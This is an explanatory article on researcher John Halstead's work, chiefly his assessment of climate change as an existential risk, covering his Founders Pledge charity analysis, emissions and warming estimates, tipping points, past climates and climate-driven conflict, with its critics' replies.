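# John Halstead on climate change and AI as existential risks

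## Who John Halstead is and what question he set out to answer

John Halstead is a researcher on global catastrophic risk, the risk of very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity recovers. He trained as a political philosopher and spent several years advising donors on climate change. In 2022 he published *Climate Change & Longtermism*, a book-length report on how much climate change threatens humanity's long-run future. He concluded that climate change is one of the world's most important problems but is very unlikely to end civilisation. He also concluded that extra effort does more good on advanced AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. He has since moved into AI research and is Director of Research at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

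An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Global catastrophic risk is a broader category. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be a global catastrophe, but it would not be existential if societies rebuilt within a century or two. Longtermism is the view that influencing the long-term future, thousands of years ahead or more, is a key moral priority. Longtermists worry most about existential risks because the losses would be permanent.

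For climate change, it also matters whether the risk is direct or indirect. Direct risk is the chance that climate change itself causes the catastrophe, through heat, failed harvests or feedbacks that amplify the warming. Indirect risk is the chance that it triggers another kind of catastrophe, above all a war between great powers.

### Career

Halstead holds a DPhil (a doctorate) in political philosophy. Early in his career, he worked as a research analyst at the Global Priorities Project, part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes using evidence to do as much good as possible. His author page at Giving What We Can lists that job and articles he wrote in March and April 2015.

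He then joined Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, and had written a report on climate change there by 2018. He gives his title there as Head of Applied Research in his forum profile, *John G. Halstead*. He next held a research fellowship at the Forethought Foundation, where from 2021 he worked on the climate research for *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill's book on longtermism. After that he worked for a time as an independent researcher.

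GovAI set up a Threat Modelling Team in 2025. A threat model sets out, step by step, the ways a technology might end up hurting people, and estimates the probability and scale of the damage. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025*, Luca Righetti started the team and Halstead then took over as leader. GovAI wrote that report at the start of 2026, and its staff page, *John Halstead*, now describes him as the team's former leader, so he must have become Director of Research during 2026. Under Halstead, the team worked on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control over AI systems.

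### Climate research at Founders Pledge

Halstead alone wrote *Climate change* (2018), the first Founders Pledge report on the subject. He scored approaches to the problem partly on neglectedness, meaning how little money and work they receive relative to their size, and recommended two charities. One was the Clean Air Task Force, which lobbies in the United States for limits on fossil fuel power and for low-carbon innovation. The other was the Coalition for Rainforest Nations, an intergovernmental body of more than fifty countries. Both try to change policy and do little direct work.

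SoGive, a group that analyses charities, criticised the rainforest recommendation in detail. The Coalition had championed REDD+, a United Nations scheme that pays countries $5 for each tonne of carbon dioxide they keep out of the air by slowing deforestation. Writing for SoGive in *Why we think the Founders Pledge report overrates CfRN*, Sanjay found that payments had covered only about 255 million of the 6.3 billion tonnes the UN had approved, or about 4%. SoGive also objected that Halstead's model ignored what governments would otherwise have done with the money.

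Halstead conceded that his pessimistic case had assumed too much funding, but said it also assumed a cost of $30 a tonne, six times SoGive's figure, so the two errors roughly cancelled. His reply about the diverted money was less convincing. He said that almost no charity evaluation counts such costs, and that the money would probably not have done much good elsewhere. But a commenter, Max Daniel, pointed out that the Coalition's main purpose is to redirect other people's budgets. For such a charity, the alternative use of those budgets is central to the calculation. SoGive still thought the Coalition was a good choice, but not as good as Halstead had claimed.

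By then Founders Pledge had hired a climate specialist, Johannes Ackva, to revisit the research. He joined in autumn 2019 and, according to Founders Pledge's staff page *Johannes Ackva*, has led the climate work since 2020. The successor to Halstead's report, Founders Pledge's *Climate change report* (2020), came out under the organisation's name. Ackva and Halstead (2020) published its summary, *Climate change executive summary*, under their own names that October.

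Founders Pledge's *Climate change report* treats climate change as one side of an energy problem. Its summary sets climate change beside air pollution, which kills about 5 million people a year, and energy poverty, which leaves some 940 million people without electricity. Differences in energy consumption account for 80% of the variation in the Human Development Index, a measure that combines income, health and education, so a climate strategy has to work in a world that uses far more energy than today's. If 11 billion people in 2100 each used as much energy as the average Bulgarian does now, demand would nearly double, from about 160,000 to 310,000 terawatt-hours a year. Forecasters expect most of the growth over the next thirty years to come from outside Europe and North America.

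A Western donor has little influence over power stations in Asia, but the price of clean technology still affects them. Ackva and Halstead give the example of Germany, which subsidised solar panels on a huge scale in the early 2000s. The subsidies reduced Germany's own emissions somewhat. They also made solar cheaper for every other country without a treaty, and Ackva and Halstead expect that effect to matter much more for the climate.

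They advised donors to fund advocacy for innovation in neglected low-carbon technologies. They favoured advocacy because governments and companies spend so much more than philanthropists do; Ackva has estimated that philanthropy makes up about one two-hundredth of all climate spending. The case for neglected technologies is that a donor's money makes more difference there. Founders Pledge argued in its introduction to its climate fund that an extra dollar changes little for a popular technology such as solar power, because some other government or company is probably about to do the same work.

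Donors had neglected some low-carbon technologies. Between 2011 and 2015, major American philanthropists gave about $187 million to renewables and energy efficiency, $1.3 million to carbon capture and storage (trapping carbon dioxide and burying it) and nothing to nuclear power. Yet on a path to 2°C of warming, carbon capture might avert about 164 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2020 and 2050, compared with 55 billion for solar and wind. Founders Pledge described its estimates of this kind as rough but probably right to within a factor of ten.

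To compare funding energy innovation with cutting emissions directly, Founders Pledge estimated that each dollar put into innovation averts more than one tonne of carbon dioxide. It started from US Department of Energy figures, then added benefits after 2040 and benefits in other countries, which it assumed to be half as strong as those in the US.

A donor with $1 million could avert 200,000 tonnes at the REDD+ price of $5 a tonne. If the donor instead funded a campaign with a one in ten chance of moving $100 million of public money into research on a neglected technology, the campaign would move $10 million on average. At one tonne per dollar, that would avert 10 million tonnes, fifty times as many. Even with a one in 500 chance of success, the campaign would match the REDD+ purchase. The campaign's budget and odds are illustrative, but the example shows why a small, uncertain influence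 over a large budget can avert more emissions than a sure purchase. As SoGive found, however, much of the gain disappears if the $100 million comes out of other useful climate spending.

Founders Pledge's estimates for real charities were of the same order of magnitude. The 2018 report estimated $0.29 per tonne for the Clean Air Task Force's future work, with a pessimistic figure of $5.50 and an optimistic one of $0.03. In a 2020 talk, *An update to our thinking on climate change*, Ackva gave a looser figure of a dollar a tonne, "and probably quite a bit less". Ackva also estimated that someone who switches to an electric car and inspires ten other people to do the same saves around 20 tonnes, while a $1,000 donation to the best climate charities saves about a hundred times as much.

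R. Bressler had estimated that every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 cause one extra death by 2100. In the comments on *Cost-effectiveness of climate change interventions*, an essay on the cost of saving lives by cutting emissions, Bressler used this to convert the figures into lives, calculating that the Task Force would avert a death for about $1,290 on the realistic estimate, $133 on the optimistic one and $24,400 on the pessimistic one. The calculation counts only deaths from heat and cold, leaving out those from flooding, hunger, disease and war. The more than hundredfold spread deserves as much attention as the middle figure. Each estimate depends on a long series of steps, from a donation to a campaign, a law, a cheaper technology and finally lower emissions, and an error at any step carries through to the result.

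Critics also doubted that neglect is a good sign. In the comments on *New research on effective climate charities*, the announcement of the 2018 report, an employee of the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory argued that philanthropists had rightly given up on nuclear power because it could not compete with renewables on cost, so the absence of other donors should count against nuclear advocacy. Halstead replied that he thought the Task Force's nuclear work would probably fail. He backed it because even a modest chance of making nuclear power as cheap as gas in many countries would be worth a great deal, and because China and South Korea already built cheap plants. Neglect alone cannot settle this dispute, because it raises the value of a donation only if the neglected work has a real chance of succeeding.

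Founders Pledge later credited the Task Force with averting emissions at $0.11 a tonne through its work on an American tax credit for storing carbon. A commenter on *Climate recommendations in EA*, which compares the advice of two climate charity advisers, thought the credit would probably increase emissions overall, in which case the Task Force's success would have added to emissions.

Halstead helped set up the Founders Pledge Climate Change Fund, which pools donations and distributes them according to this strategy. Its first grant, $250,000, went to TerraPraxis, a small British nonprofit that promotes advanced nuclear power. After the 2020 US election, it gave $1.25 million to the Clean Air Task Force and to Carbon180, which works on removing carbon dioxide from the air. In *Addressing climate change*, a guide for Giving What We Can, Halstead listed those three as the fund's recommended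 charities and no longer included the rainforest coalition.

Ackva now manages the fund, which has grown a great deal. It granted $38.8 million in 2025, according to Founders Pledge's *Climate Fund Impact Report 2025*. The largest share, $22.8 million, went through DEPLOY/US to build up right-of-centre American groups working on climate and clean energy, a field that had been receiving about $30 million a year. Another $5 million supported plans to convert Asian coal plants to clean energy. The fund also spent $3.5 million to keep a network of innovation advocates together after Breakthrough Energy, until then the largest funder of energy innovation policy, closed its policy programme. By September 2026, donors had contributed $178 million in total, according to Founders Pledge's *Climate Fund* page, and the fund had granted $86 million.

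### The question behind the 2022 report

In the 2018 exchange, Halstead explained that he ranked solar and wind low on his list because they already had plenty of support, though he expected them to play a big part. If we apply the same test to whole problems, climate change looks rather like solar power, because it is very important and already well funded.

His colleagues had begun to make that comparison. Founders Pledge's *Safeguarding the future report*, a 2019 summary with no named author, placed biotechnology and advanced AI first among threats to civilisation, with nuclear war and climate change "also posing some risk". It added that most of the climate risk seemed to be very indirect. Nobody had measured that indirect risk. In his 2020 talk, Ackva agreed that climate change could make war between great powers more likely, but said he knew of no solid estimate of how much this added: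 "I can't say anything smart about it right now." The direct risk was also unsettled. The summary that Ackva and Halstead wrote that year still gave a 1 in 20 chance of more than 6°C of eventual warming on current policy. Two years later, Halstead would cut that figure to well below 1%.

Halstead began the new report in 2021 as part of the research for MacAskill's book, and published it among the book's supplementary materials. He wanted it to be the most complete treatment yet of climate change from a longtermist point of view. The subject suits that point of view unusually well because carbon dioxide concentrations will take hundreds of thousands of years to return to natural levels unless people remove the gas. On current policy, the sea will most likely rise about 75 centimetres this century and about 10 metres over 10,000 years.

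Halstead was looking for outcomes that would change humanity's prospects, which not all lasting harm does. These were extinction, a collapse of civilisation, a permanent change for the worse in human values, and prolonged economic stagnation. In most of the report, he tries to estimate how likely climate change is to cause any of them, directly or through conflict.

Halstead uses the estimates to ask what people who want to have the greatest possible impact should do with their time and money now, given how the rest of society spends its resources. The answer depends on what one more unit of money or work would achieve on top of what others already spend. As of 2022, philanthropists gave roughly $10 billion a year to climate causes, and society as a whole spent about $1 trillion. Advising the next donor to give elsewhere does not imply that society spends too much on climate change. Halstead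 wanted governments and companies to spend more on it, and wished that the other global catastrophic risks received comparable attention.

He also set a very high bar, which was whether a climate project is the best available use of the money. A project can fall short of that and still be well worth funding, so he could help to start a climate fund and then advise people seeking the greatest impact to look first at other risks. He does not think his ranking depends on longtermism. He thinks someone who cares only about people alive today should have the same priorities, because he puts the risks from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war in this century much higher than most people do.

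## Why Halstead thinks climate change will not cause extinction

To estimate the direct risk, Halstead asks how much greenhouse gas people will emit, how much warming will follow, and how much harm the warming will do. At each step he considers the likely outcome and then the worst one he finds plausible. The worst cases matter more for extinction because few researchers think the 2 or 3°C of warming now expected could kill everyone.

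### Emissions

Halstead thinks current policy points to RCP4.5, a medium-low pathway among the standard ones climate researchers use for greenhouse gas concentrations. On RCP4.5, carbon dioxide reaches about 550 parts per million (ppm) by 2100, compared with 278 before the Industrial Revolution and about 415 when Halstead wrote. On the very high pathway, RCP8.5, it reaches about 900 ppm. Halstead puts the chance of RCP8.5 closer to 1 in 1,000 than 1 in 100, though many studies used to treat it as the world's likely course without new climate policy.

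Halstead's main reason is that newer models can reproduce RCP8.5 only by assuming that people will burn far more coal per head than they do now, even as average income rises to $140,000 a person by 2100. He finds it hard to believe that a world so rich would have made so little progress on clean energy. The models have also underestimated how quickly solar power would get cheaper. Of 2,905 projections for 2010 to 2020, none had its cost falling by more than 6% a year, but it fell by 15% a year.

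The newer evidence mostly supports him. In November 2025 Climate Action Tracker, a group that assesses national climate policies, estimated 2.6°C of warming by 2100 on current policy, close to the 2.7°C that Halstead took from its earlier work. The United Nations Environment Programme estimated a two in three chance of staying below 2.8°C, so its central estimate is lower than that. The scientists who design scenarios for the next round of climate models have also set their highest pathway below RCP8.5.

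His expectation that climate policy would keep getting stronger has been less accurate. He cited the Inflation Reduction Act, which passed the US Senate while he was writing, and thought that with more policies like it, warming would most likely end up between 2 and 2.5°C. In 2025 Congress cut back much of the Act's support for clean energy. His estimate of warming under current policy has held, but his lower estimate depends on progress that has since slowed in the United States.

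To assess the worst case, Halstead considers how much carbon people could burn. Some studies assume 5 or even 10 trillion tonnes, and one modelled the release of 12 trillion. (A tonne of carbon makes about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide.) Totals this large include all the fossil fuel in the ground, 93% of which is coal, much of it in narrow seams more than a kilometre down. Miners typically recover about 80% of a surface deposit, half of an underground one, and perhaps 20% in difficult seams. Estimates of how much fossil fuel people could extract range from about 1 to 3 trillion tonnes of carbon.

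Halstead uses 3 trillion tonnes, which is above all the estimates he found. He says he has little confidence in those estimates, because one of the researchers behind them told him that they involve many judgement calls. Companies would need underground coal gasification to extract most of the deep coal, which means setting fire to a seam and piping out the gas. Engineers have tried to make this commercial for more than a century without success. If they never manage it, about 1.2 trillion tonnes could be extracted.

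Halstead can think of two ways people might burn all the fossil fuels. In one, AI sets off explosive economic growth powered by fossil fuels. He thinks explosive growth is quite possible this century but doubts it would run on coal, because the same technological progress should make clean energy cheap. In the other, progress on clean energy stops permanently while coal extraction improves greatly. He puts the chance of that at about 1 in 500,000. One of his reviewers thought a key input to this figure was ten times too low, and correcting it would raise the chance to 1 in 50,000.

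Neither figure includes the AI route. Halstead gives no number for it, which is an important gap. If explosive growth had a 1 in 10 chance of happening, and then a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading people to burn all the fossil fuel, it would add a risk of 1 in 100,000, five times his estimate for the stalled path.

### Warming

Climate sensitivity is the long-run warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, could not exclude values as high as 6°C. The possibility of such high values was central to the economist Martin Weitzman's case for treating climate change as a potential catastrophe. In 2015 Weitzman and Gernot Wagner put the chance of more than 6°C of warming at 11% under what then looked like current policy.

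The IPCC's 2021 assessment narrowed the range to between 2 and 5°C, with 90% confidence. It combined evidence from temperature records, the physics of feedbacks, and the climates of the distant past, which are partly independent of one another. A value of 6°C might be compatible with one of these kinds of evidence, but it fits badly with all of them together. When the study that pioneered this approach, by Steven Sherwood and colleagues, left out the evidence on feedbacks and used a starting assumption that favours high values, the upper end rose to 6.9°C. Justifying that figure would mean rejecting much of what physicists know about the climate.

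With the newer range, Halstead estimates that warming by 2100 on current policy will most likely be 2.7°C, with about a 5% chance of reaching 4°C and well below a 1% chance of passing 6°C. His chapter on warming instead gives a 5% chance of more than 3.5°C, but that figure comes from the IPCC's range for RCP4.5, which takes emissions as given. The statisticians Peiran Liu and Adrian Raftery also allow for uncertainty about emissions and put the 5% threshold at 3.9°C, so the 4°C figure, which Halstead gives in his summary, is the better one to use.

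Worst-case warming can be estimated from the total carbon emitted, because the two rise roughly in line. The IPCC's best estimate is 1.65°C for each trillion tonnes, with a likely range of 1.0 to 2.3°C. People have already emitted nearly half a trillion tonnes from fossil fuels and cement. Another 3 trillion would bring the warming from carbon dioxide to about 5.7°C. Including other greenhouse gases, Halstead estimates a total of 7°C, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.5°C. He would expect about 3.5°C if people burned only the fuel they can reach without gasifying coal.

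Some climate scientists still think the IPCC's central estimate of sensitivity, 3°C, is too low. James Hansen and colleagues argued in 2025 for about 4.5°C, which is within the IPCC's range. If they are right, every figure in this step is too low, and the chance of 4°C of warming on current policy is much higher than 1 in 20. Halstead also questions his own worst case, because Sherwood and colleagues studied CO2 concentrations only up to about 1,100 ppm, and burning all the fossil fuel would raise the concentration to about 1,600 ppm.

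Extreme warming would take a long time unless AI sped up the burning of fossil fuels. At today's rate, emitting 3 trillion tonnes of carbon would take 300 years, and people could change course along the way. Halstead calculates that if the rich democracies spent 6% of their income for a century on machines that pull carbon dioxide from the air, they could lower temperatures by about 1.5°C. He guesses that once warming passed 4°C, there would be a better than even chance that some major powers would cut their emissions to zero and spend at least 2% of their income on removing carbon dioxide this way.

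### Food and income

Heat and drought reduce harvests, but a longer growing season and extra carbon dioxide partly make up for the losses. Hunger depends on how the net loss compares with improvements in farming, and crop yields have roughly tripled in the past 60 years. Halstead concludes that even at 4°C of warming the average person will probably have more food than today, though less than without climate change. He expects severe harm in poor countries that depend on rain-fed farming, and thinks a significant share of people in low- and middle-income countries may end up worse off than they are now.

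To estimate the economic damage, Halstead has to choose between two methods that give very different answers. "Bottom-up" studies estimate the damage to each sector, such as farming, flood defence, health and energy, and add up the results. They typically find that 4°C would cost about 5% of world income. "Top-down" studies extrapolate from how whole economies have responded to temperature in the past. Some find losses of around 25% at the same warming.

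Halstead trusts the bottom-up studies more than the top-down ones. He used to be critical of them because their results depended so much on assumptions about warming above 4.4°C, on which there was almost no research. Now that warming of that size looks very unlikely, the studies can rely on a large literature about lower temperatures. He objects that the top-down results change a great deal with small changes in the statistical model. They also mostly measure how economies react to a hot year, which may be a poor guide to how people adapt to a climate that warms over decades. But he accepts that the bottom-up totals are too low, because they leave out tipping points, conflict and the possibility that warming slows growth itself.

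In December 2025, a prominent top-down study in *Nature* was retracted. It had estimated a loss of 19% of world income by the middle of the century, but critics showed that faulty data from a single country, Uzbekistan, had skewed the results. Halstead had warned about this kind of fragility. Other top-down estimates have gone up, however. Timothy Neal and colleagues argued in 2025 that earlier studies had looked only at each country's own weather and missed the damage that arrives through trade. Including weather elsewhere raised their estimate of the loss at 4°C of warming to about 40% of income per person. It is too early to tell whether Halstead's 5% is right, and by his own account it is a low estimate.

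The choice of damage estimate matters less for the risk of extinction than it seems. If income per person would triple by 2100 in a stable climate, which is well below what many economic scenarios assume, a 5% loss would leave people 2.85 times as rich as today, and a 40% loss would leave them 1.8 times as rich. These are averages, and some countries might not grow at all. A 40% loss would be immense, but still far from the end of civilisation.

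### Tipping points

These estimates could all be wrong if warming crossed a tipping point, a threshold past which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly. Halstead worries most about losing stratocumulus, the low, flat clouds that cover large parts of the subtropical oceans and reflect sunlight back to space. In a 2019 model by Tapio Schneider and colleagues, these clouds break up when carbon dioxide passes about 1,200 ppm, adding 8°C of warming to the 5°C that would already have occurred. The change would probably take years to decades. Halstead thinks hundreds of millions of people could plausibly die, and that survivors would face an extreme greenhouse climate lasting millennia.

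It is uncertain whether the clouds would behave this way, and under other assumptions the model's threshold could be anywhere between 1,400 and 2,200 ppm. CO2 reaches only about 550 ppm by 2100 under RCP4.5, and about 900 ppm even under RCP8.5. Reaching the threshold would require burning close to all the fossil fuel, so this danger depends almost entirely on the first step of the argument.

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation is the system of currents that carries warm water north. If it collapsed, the lands around the North Atlantic would become cooler and drier and, more seriously, the monsoons that bring rain to India and West Africa would probably weaken. Halstead put the chance of collapse at 1 to 5% for 4°C of warming, and said that the models behind this estimate probably understate the risk.

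Later research has weakened this number more than any of the others. In 2025, Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues looked at the few climate models that run for centuries past 2100. The circulation shut down in about 70% of runs with high emissions, 37% with intermediate emissions and 25% with low emissions. These percentages are rough because there are so few models, but intermediate emissions are roughly what current policy implies. Earlier that year, Jonathan Baker and colleagues found that the circulation weakened but survived in all 34 models they examined, even under extreme conditions, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept it going. But most models stop at 2100, and a longtermist has no reason to ignore what happens after that.

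A collapse would be a humanitarian disaster, but Halstead does not think it would end farming. In one study, the share of Britain's land suited to crops falls from 32% to 7% without irrigation. Irrigation would prevent the loss for a little over £800 million a year. Halstead says this is 0.3% of national income, but it is about 0.04%, so his error makes irrigation look more expensive and weakens his own case. India and the Sahel countries would find it much harder to pay for such measures. Halstead knew of no study of how a collapse would affect harvests worldwide.

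His third worry is the West Antarctic Ice Sheet. Scientists are deeply uncertain about how quickly the sea will rise if warming passes 3°C, and a collapse of the ice sheet could add around 5 metres in a century. That would probably flood many large cities, especially in Asia.

Halstead thinks thawing permafrost matters much less, adding perhaps 0.1°C. One reader objected that he had underestimated the carbon in the frozen ground, which the reader put at 1.5 trillion tonnes. That is three times all the carbon people have released from fossil fuels, but the warming depends on how much of it escapes. If a tenth reached the air as carbon dioxide, it would add about 0.25°C by the IPCC's ratio. Some would come out as methane, which traps more heat while it lasts. A correction of this size would raise Halstead's warming figures somewhat, but it would not show how warming could cause extinction.

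### Past warm periods and the runaway greenhouse

Models might all be wrong in the same direction, so Halstead also looks at what happened when the Earth was much hotter. About 56 million years ago, during the Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum, the planet warmed by some 5°C, to about 17°C above pre-industrial temperatures. Many mammals evolved smaller bodies and some single-celled organisms on the seabed died out, but there was no mass extinction. A few million years later, temperatures stayed about 14°C above pre-industrial levels for some 6 million years, and life on land flourished.

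Older episodes were much deadlier. The eruptions that ended the Permian period, 252 million years ago, released 30 to 40 trillion tonnes of carbon, at least ten times the amount in all recoverable fossil fuel. About 90% of marine species disappeared. Halstead also doubts that carbon dioxide killed life on land, because the lava seems to have burned through salt deposits and released gases that destroyed the ozone layer. Nearly all land was then joined in one supercontinent, Pangea, and its dry interior and short coastline slowed the removal of carbon from the air. Halstead finds no link between warming and mass extinction since Pangea broke up.

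The obvious weakness in this comparison is that the planet is warming much faster now. Temperatures rose by about 0.05°C a century in the Thermal Maximum, while people are on course to warm the planet by around 2°C in one century. Species that can migrate or adapt over thousands of years may not be able to do so in decades. Halstead's best reply is that few plant species died out at the end of the last ice age, when some regions warmed as fast as they are expected to now. Parts of Europe warmed by 2 to 5°C within 200 years, and Greenland perhaps by 10°C within 60.

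Many large mammals went extinct, including mammoths and giant ground sloths. Halstead is more than 90% confident that human hunters were the main cause, though he says specialists are about evenly divided. The animals had survived many earlier swings in climate, and they disappeared from one continent after another around the time people arrived. He makes a good case, but a reader who gives more weight to the specialists' disagreement will find the episode less reassuring than he does.

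Past climates are better evidence about whether the planet could become uninhabitable than about whether farming would survive, since they predate farming. In a runaway greenhouse, heat evaporates water and the vapour traps more heat, until the oceans have evaporated completely. In the models Halstead cites, this would take at least 3,000 ppm of carbon dioxide, nearly twice what burning all the fossil fuel would produce. Concentrations probably passed 2,000 ppm in the Thermal Maximum without causing a runaway greenhouse.

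### How low can the estimate go?

Halstead built several models of direct extinction risk and could not get any of them to give a risk above 1 in 100,000 over all time. In the simplest, he multiplies the 1 in 500,000 chance that stalled progress leads people to burn all the fossil fuel by the 1 in 6 chance that warming then exceeds 9.6°C, which gives about 1 in 3 million. With his reviewer's more pessimistic input, the result would be 1 in 300,000. The calculation is conservative in one way, because it counts any warming above 9.6°C as the end of humanity, and Halstead thinks farming could continue even then.

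Critics have objected that no argument of this type can justify being more than 99.9% sure, because each step relies on young sciences and on forecasts about technology centuries ahead. An estimate of 1 in 3 million is meaningful only if the chance of a serious mistake in the reasoning is even smaller, and it plainly is not. Halstead himself says there may be damaging tipping points nobody has found.

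His defenders reply that his argument could be mistaken without climate change causing extinction. For people to die out, the science would have to greatly underestimate the danger, through some mechanism that also defeated every attempt to adapt over decades or centuries. Evidence from past climates is especially useful here because it does not depend on economic forecasts or modern climate models. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that Halstead has badly misjudged how the climate works, and a 1 in 100 chance that humanity would die out if he had. The risk would then be 1 in 10,000, which is ten times his upper limit but still means a more than 99.9% chance that climate change will not directly cause extinction. The objection therefore casts much more doubt on the precision of his figure than on his conclusion.

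In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave the best-known higher estimate, a chance of about 1 in 1,000 that climate change causes an existential catastrophe in the next century. David Thorstad, a philosopher who criticises longtermist estimates of risk on the blog *Reflective Altruism*, has used Halstead's report to argue that Ord's estimate is far too high. Thorstad suggests that if the most thorough study by someone sympathetic to longtermism finds no plausible route to extinction, Ord needs to say where the risk comes from.

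Ord's number includes a permanent collapse of civilisation, which could happen at a lower level of harm than extinction, whereas Halstead's ceiling is for extinction alone. Even so, the gap is at least a hundredfold, and Ord's figure rests largely on how much remains unknown about extreme warming. Unknowns alone would produce a risk of 1 in 1,000 if, for example, there were a 1 in 10 chance that scientists have badly misjudged the climate and a 1 in 100 chance that civilisation would then never recover. Halstead's evidence is mostly about the first of these chances. It is much less useful for estimating the second, because no past climate shows how an industrial society would cope with 7°C of warming.

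## Whether climate change could bring on a catastrophe indirectly

Halstead's critics worry that climate change could damage food supplies, economies and governments at the same time, with damage to each making the others worse. Luke Kemp of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and ten colleagues made this case in *Climate Endgame*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August 2022. Few of Halstead's critics think heat alone could kill everyone.

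Kemp and colleagues focus on famine, extreme weather, conflict and diseases carried by insects, any of which can bring on the others. A failed harvest can raise food prices, high prices can cause riots, and a government that falls cannot organise relief when the next flood comes. Researchers call harm that spreads from one system to another a cascading risk. Systemic risk is the chance that a whole system fails because its parts depend on one another.

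In a statement carried by ScienceBlog, Kemp said that financial crises, wars and outbreaks of disease could set off further calamities and stop societies from recovering from a disaster such as a nuclear war. He thinks climate change could become catastrophic "even at modest levels of warming". If he is right, Halstead's evidence that extreme warming is unlikely would not be enough to rule out a catastrophe.

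Kemp also points out that climate change has helped to bring down empires. But people rebuilt after those empires fell, so this history is better evidence that societies are vulnerable to the climate than that a collapse would be permanent. The effect of climate change on recovery matters more here, and Halstead agrees that extreme climate change would make it harder to rebuild after another catastrophe.

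*Climate Endgame* does not estimate the probability of collapse, arguing that too little research exists to support an estimate. It calls for research on whether climate change could cause mass extinctions, how it could kill very large numbers of people, and how vulnerable societies are to crises that spread through politics and finance. It proposes combining the results in a single assessment that also covers other global dangers, and it calls on the IPCC to devote a report to catastrophic climate change.

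### Assessing risks together

In *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, a 2022 talk to an effective altruism conference, Gideon Futerman went further and questioned assessing risks one by one. In what he calls the simple approach, researchers pick a hazard, such as a pathogen or a rise in temperature, and ask whether it could kill everyone or trigger something else that could. He cites Halstead's report as a good example.

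Futerman thinks researchers should pay at least as much attention to people's vulnerability, exposure and responses as to hazards. For someone with a peanut allergy, the peanut is the hazard, the allergy is the vulnerability, and being in the same room as the peanut is the exposure. Climate change might kill relatively few people directly but still leave societies much more vulnerable to other hazards.

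Futerman gives the example of a deadly pandemic that spreads through international trade. Governments respond by cutting transport, which combines with climate change to cause famines around the world, and civilisation collapses. Neither the pandemic nor climate change would have been enough without the other, so it makes little sense to ask which was the direct risk. He also points to the 2008 financial crisis and the ship that blocked the Suez Canal, whose knock-on effects were far larger than the initial shocks. But the world economy recovered from both, so they are evidence that harm can spread widely, not that it would be permanent.

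Toby Ord replied to Futerman that both approaches are useful, but that he prefers to start with a simple model and add complexity only to fix a glaring fault. He was happy to wait for people who favour complex models to produce important results. Another commenter offered such a result from research on how island nations would cope with global disasters. New Zealand grows plenty of food but moves it by road, and it had closed its only oil refinery. A researcher who looked only at hazards might well have missed this weakness, which a government can do something about. The example is a good reason to study vulnerability, but it does not show how much climate change adds to existential risk.

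### From failed harvests to war

Halstead finds it hard to see how even 8°C of warming could directly cause civilisation to collapse. He therefore thinks a chain of events set off by warming would have to lead to some other disaster to be an existential catastrophe, and the only one he considers large enough is a war between great powers. Such a war might not end civilisation by itself, but it could push governments to develop and use engineered pathogens, unsafe AI systems or weapons not yet invented. The Second World War led to the atomic bomb, and during the Cold War the Soviet Union employed more than 9,000 scientists on biological weapons.

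The most plausible route Halstead finds is that damaged harvests lead to civil conflict, which then leads to war between states. Most research on the first link comes from Africa. In 2009 Marshall Burke and colleagues predicted that warming would increase civil war in sub-Saharan Africa by about 50% by 2030, even with strong economic growth and more democracy. But the number of large civil wars in Africa fell by about half between 2002 and 2008. Burke and colleagues attributed the fall to growth and democratisation, though they had predicted that warming would outweigh both.

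In a later review of many studies, Burke and colleagues estimated that the risk of conflict between groups rises by 11% for each standard deviation of warming, a unit based on how much temperatures normally vary. Halstead thinks the true figure for civil conflict is below 5%, mainly because researchers are more likely to publish positive results than null ones and the review did not correct for this. It also counted two studies as evidence of conflict when they had found that bad weather or economic shocks can lead to democratic reform.

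Halstead miscalculates when he converts these percentages into deaths. He starts from about 5,000 battle deaths a year in Africa and assumes 8 standard deviations of warming by 2100, which corresponds to about 5°C. With an 11% increase for each standard deviation, he says, deaths would rise to 40,000 a year. But eight increases of 11% add up to 88%, which gives about 9,400 deaths, or 11,500 if the increases compound. With his preferred 5%, the total would be about 7,000, not the 6,000 he gives. The larger error exaggerates the harm and so works against his own argument. His baseline is also out of date, because his data end in 2019, before the wars in Ethiopia and Sudan.

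Burke and his leading critic, Halvard Buhaug, took part in a survey of experts on climate and conflict. Most of the experts attributed around 10% of civil conflict risk so far to the climate, and thought poverty and weak government mattered more. Halstead accepts that climate change will make civil conflict more likely in countries that remain poor and dependent on farming, but he thinks economic development will have a much larger effect on the number of civil wars.

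The evidence for the second link is better. In one study Halstead cites, a civil war in one of two countries raised the chance of a military dispute between them by 50 to 80%. Six of nine violent revolutions between 1789 and 1979 led to a war with another state within five years. Refugees can have a similar effect. Two neighbouring non-democracies that are at peace internally have about a 1.2% chance of a military dispute each year, and the arrival of 100,000 refugees adds about one percentage point. But a dispute can be just a threat or a show of force, and most people who flee bad weather stay in their own country and soon return home.

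Halstead thinks countries are unlikely to fight over water. The only recorded war fought outright over water took place 4,500 years ago between two Mesopotamian cities, while states signed more than 3,600 water treaties between 805 and 1984. He notes that the commission that manages the Indus for India and Pakistan survived two wars between them. This example is weaker now, because India suspended the Indus treaty in April 2025 after an attack in Kashmir. Even so, the quarrel over Kashmir disrupted cooperation on water, rather than the other way round.

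### Which countries would fight

Climate change seems least likely to cause the wars that worry Halstead most. Analysts usually trace the risk of war between the United States and China to China's growing power and to territorial disputes, especially over Taiwan. Even 4°C of warming would have little effect on either, because both countries can afford to adapt. For the United States and Russia, the main danger is either NATO expansion or Russian nationalism, depending on which explanation of the invasion of Ukraine one accepts. Halstead does not see how climate change would much affect either.

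India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, share a disputed border, and have fought several wars. About 40% of workers in each country are in farming, and both countries will suffer badly from heat. In 1971, refugees from what is now Bangladesh helped draw India into a war with Pakistan. Climate change could also cause unrest in India that makes war with China more likely, though Halstead thinks this link is weaker because China is richer and less exposed.

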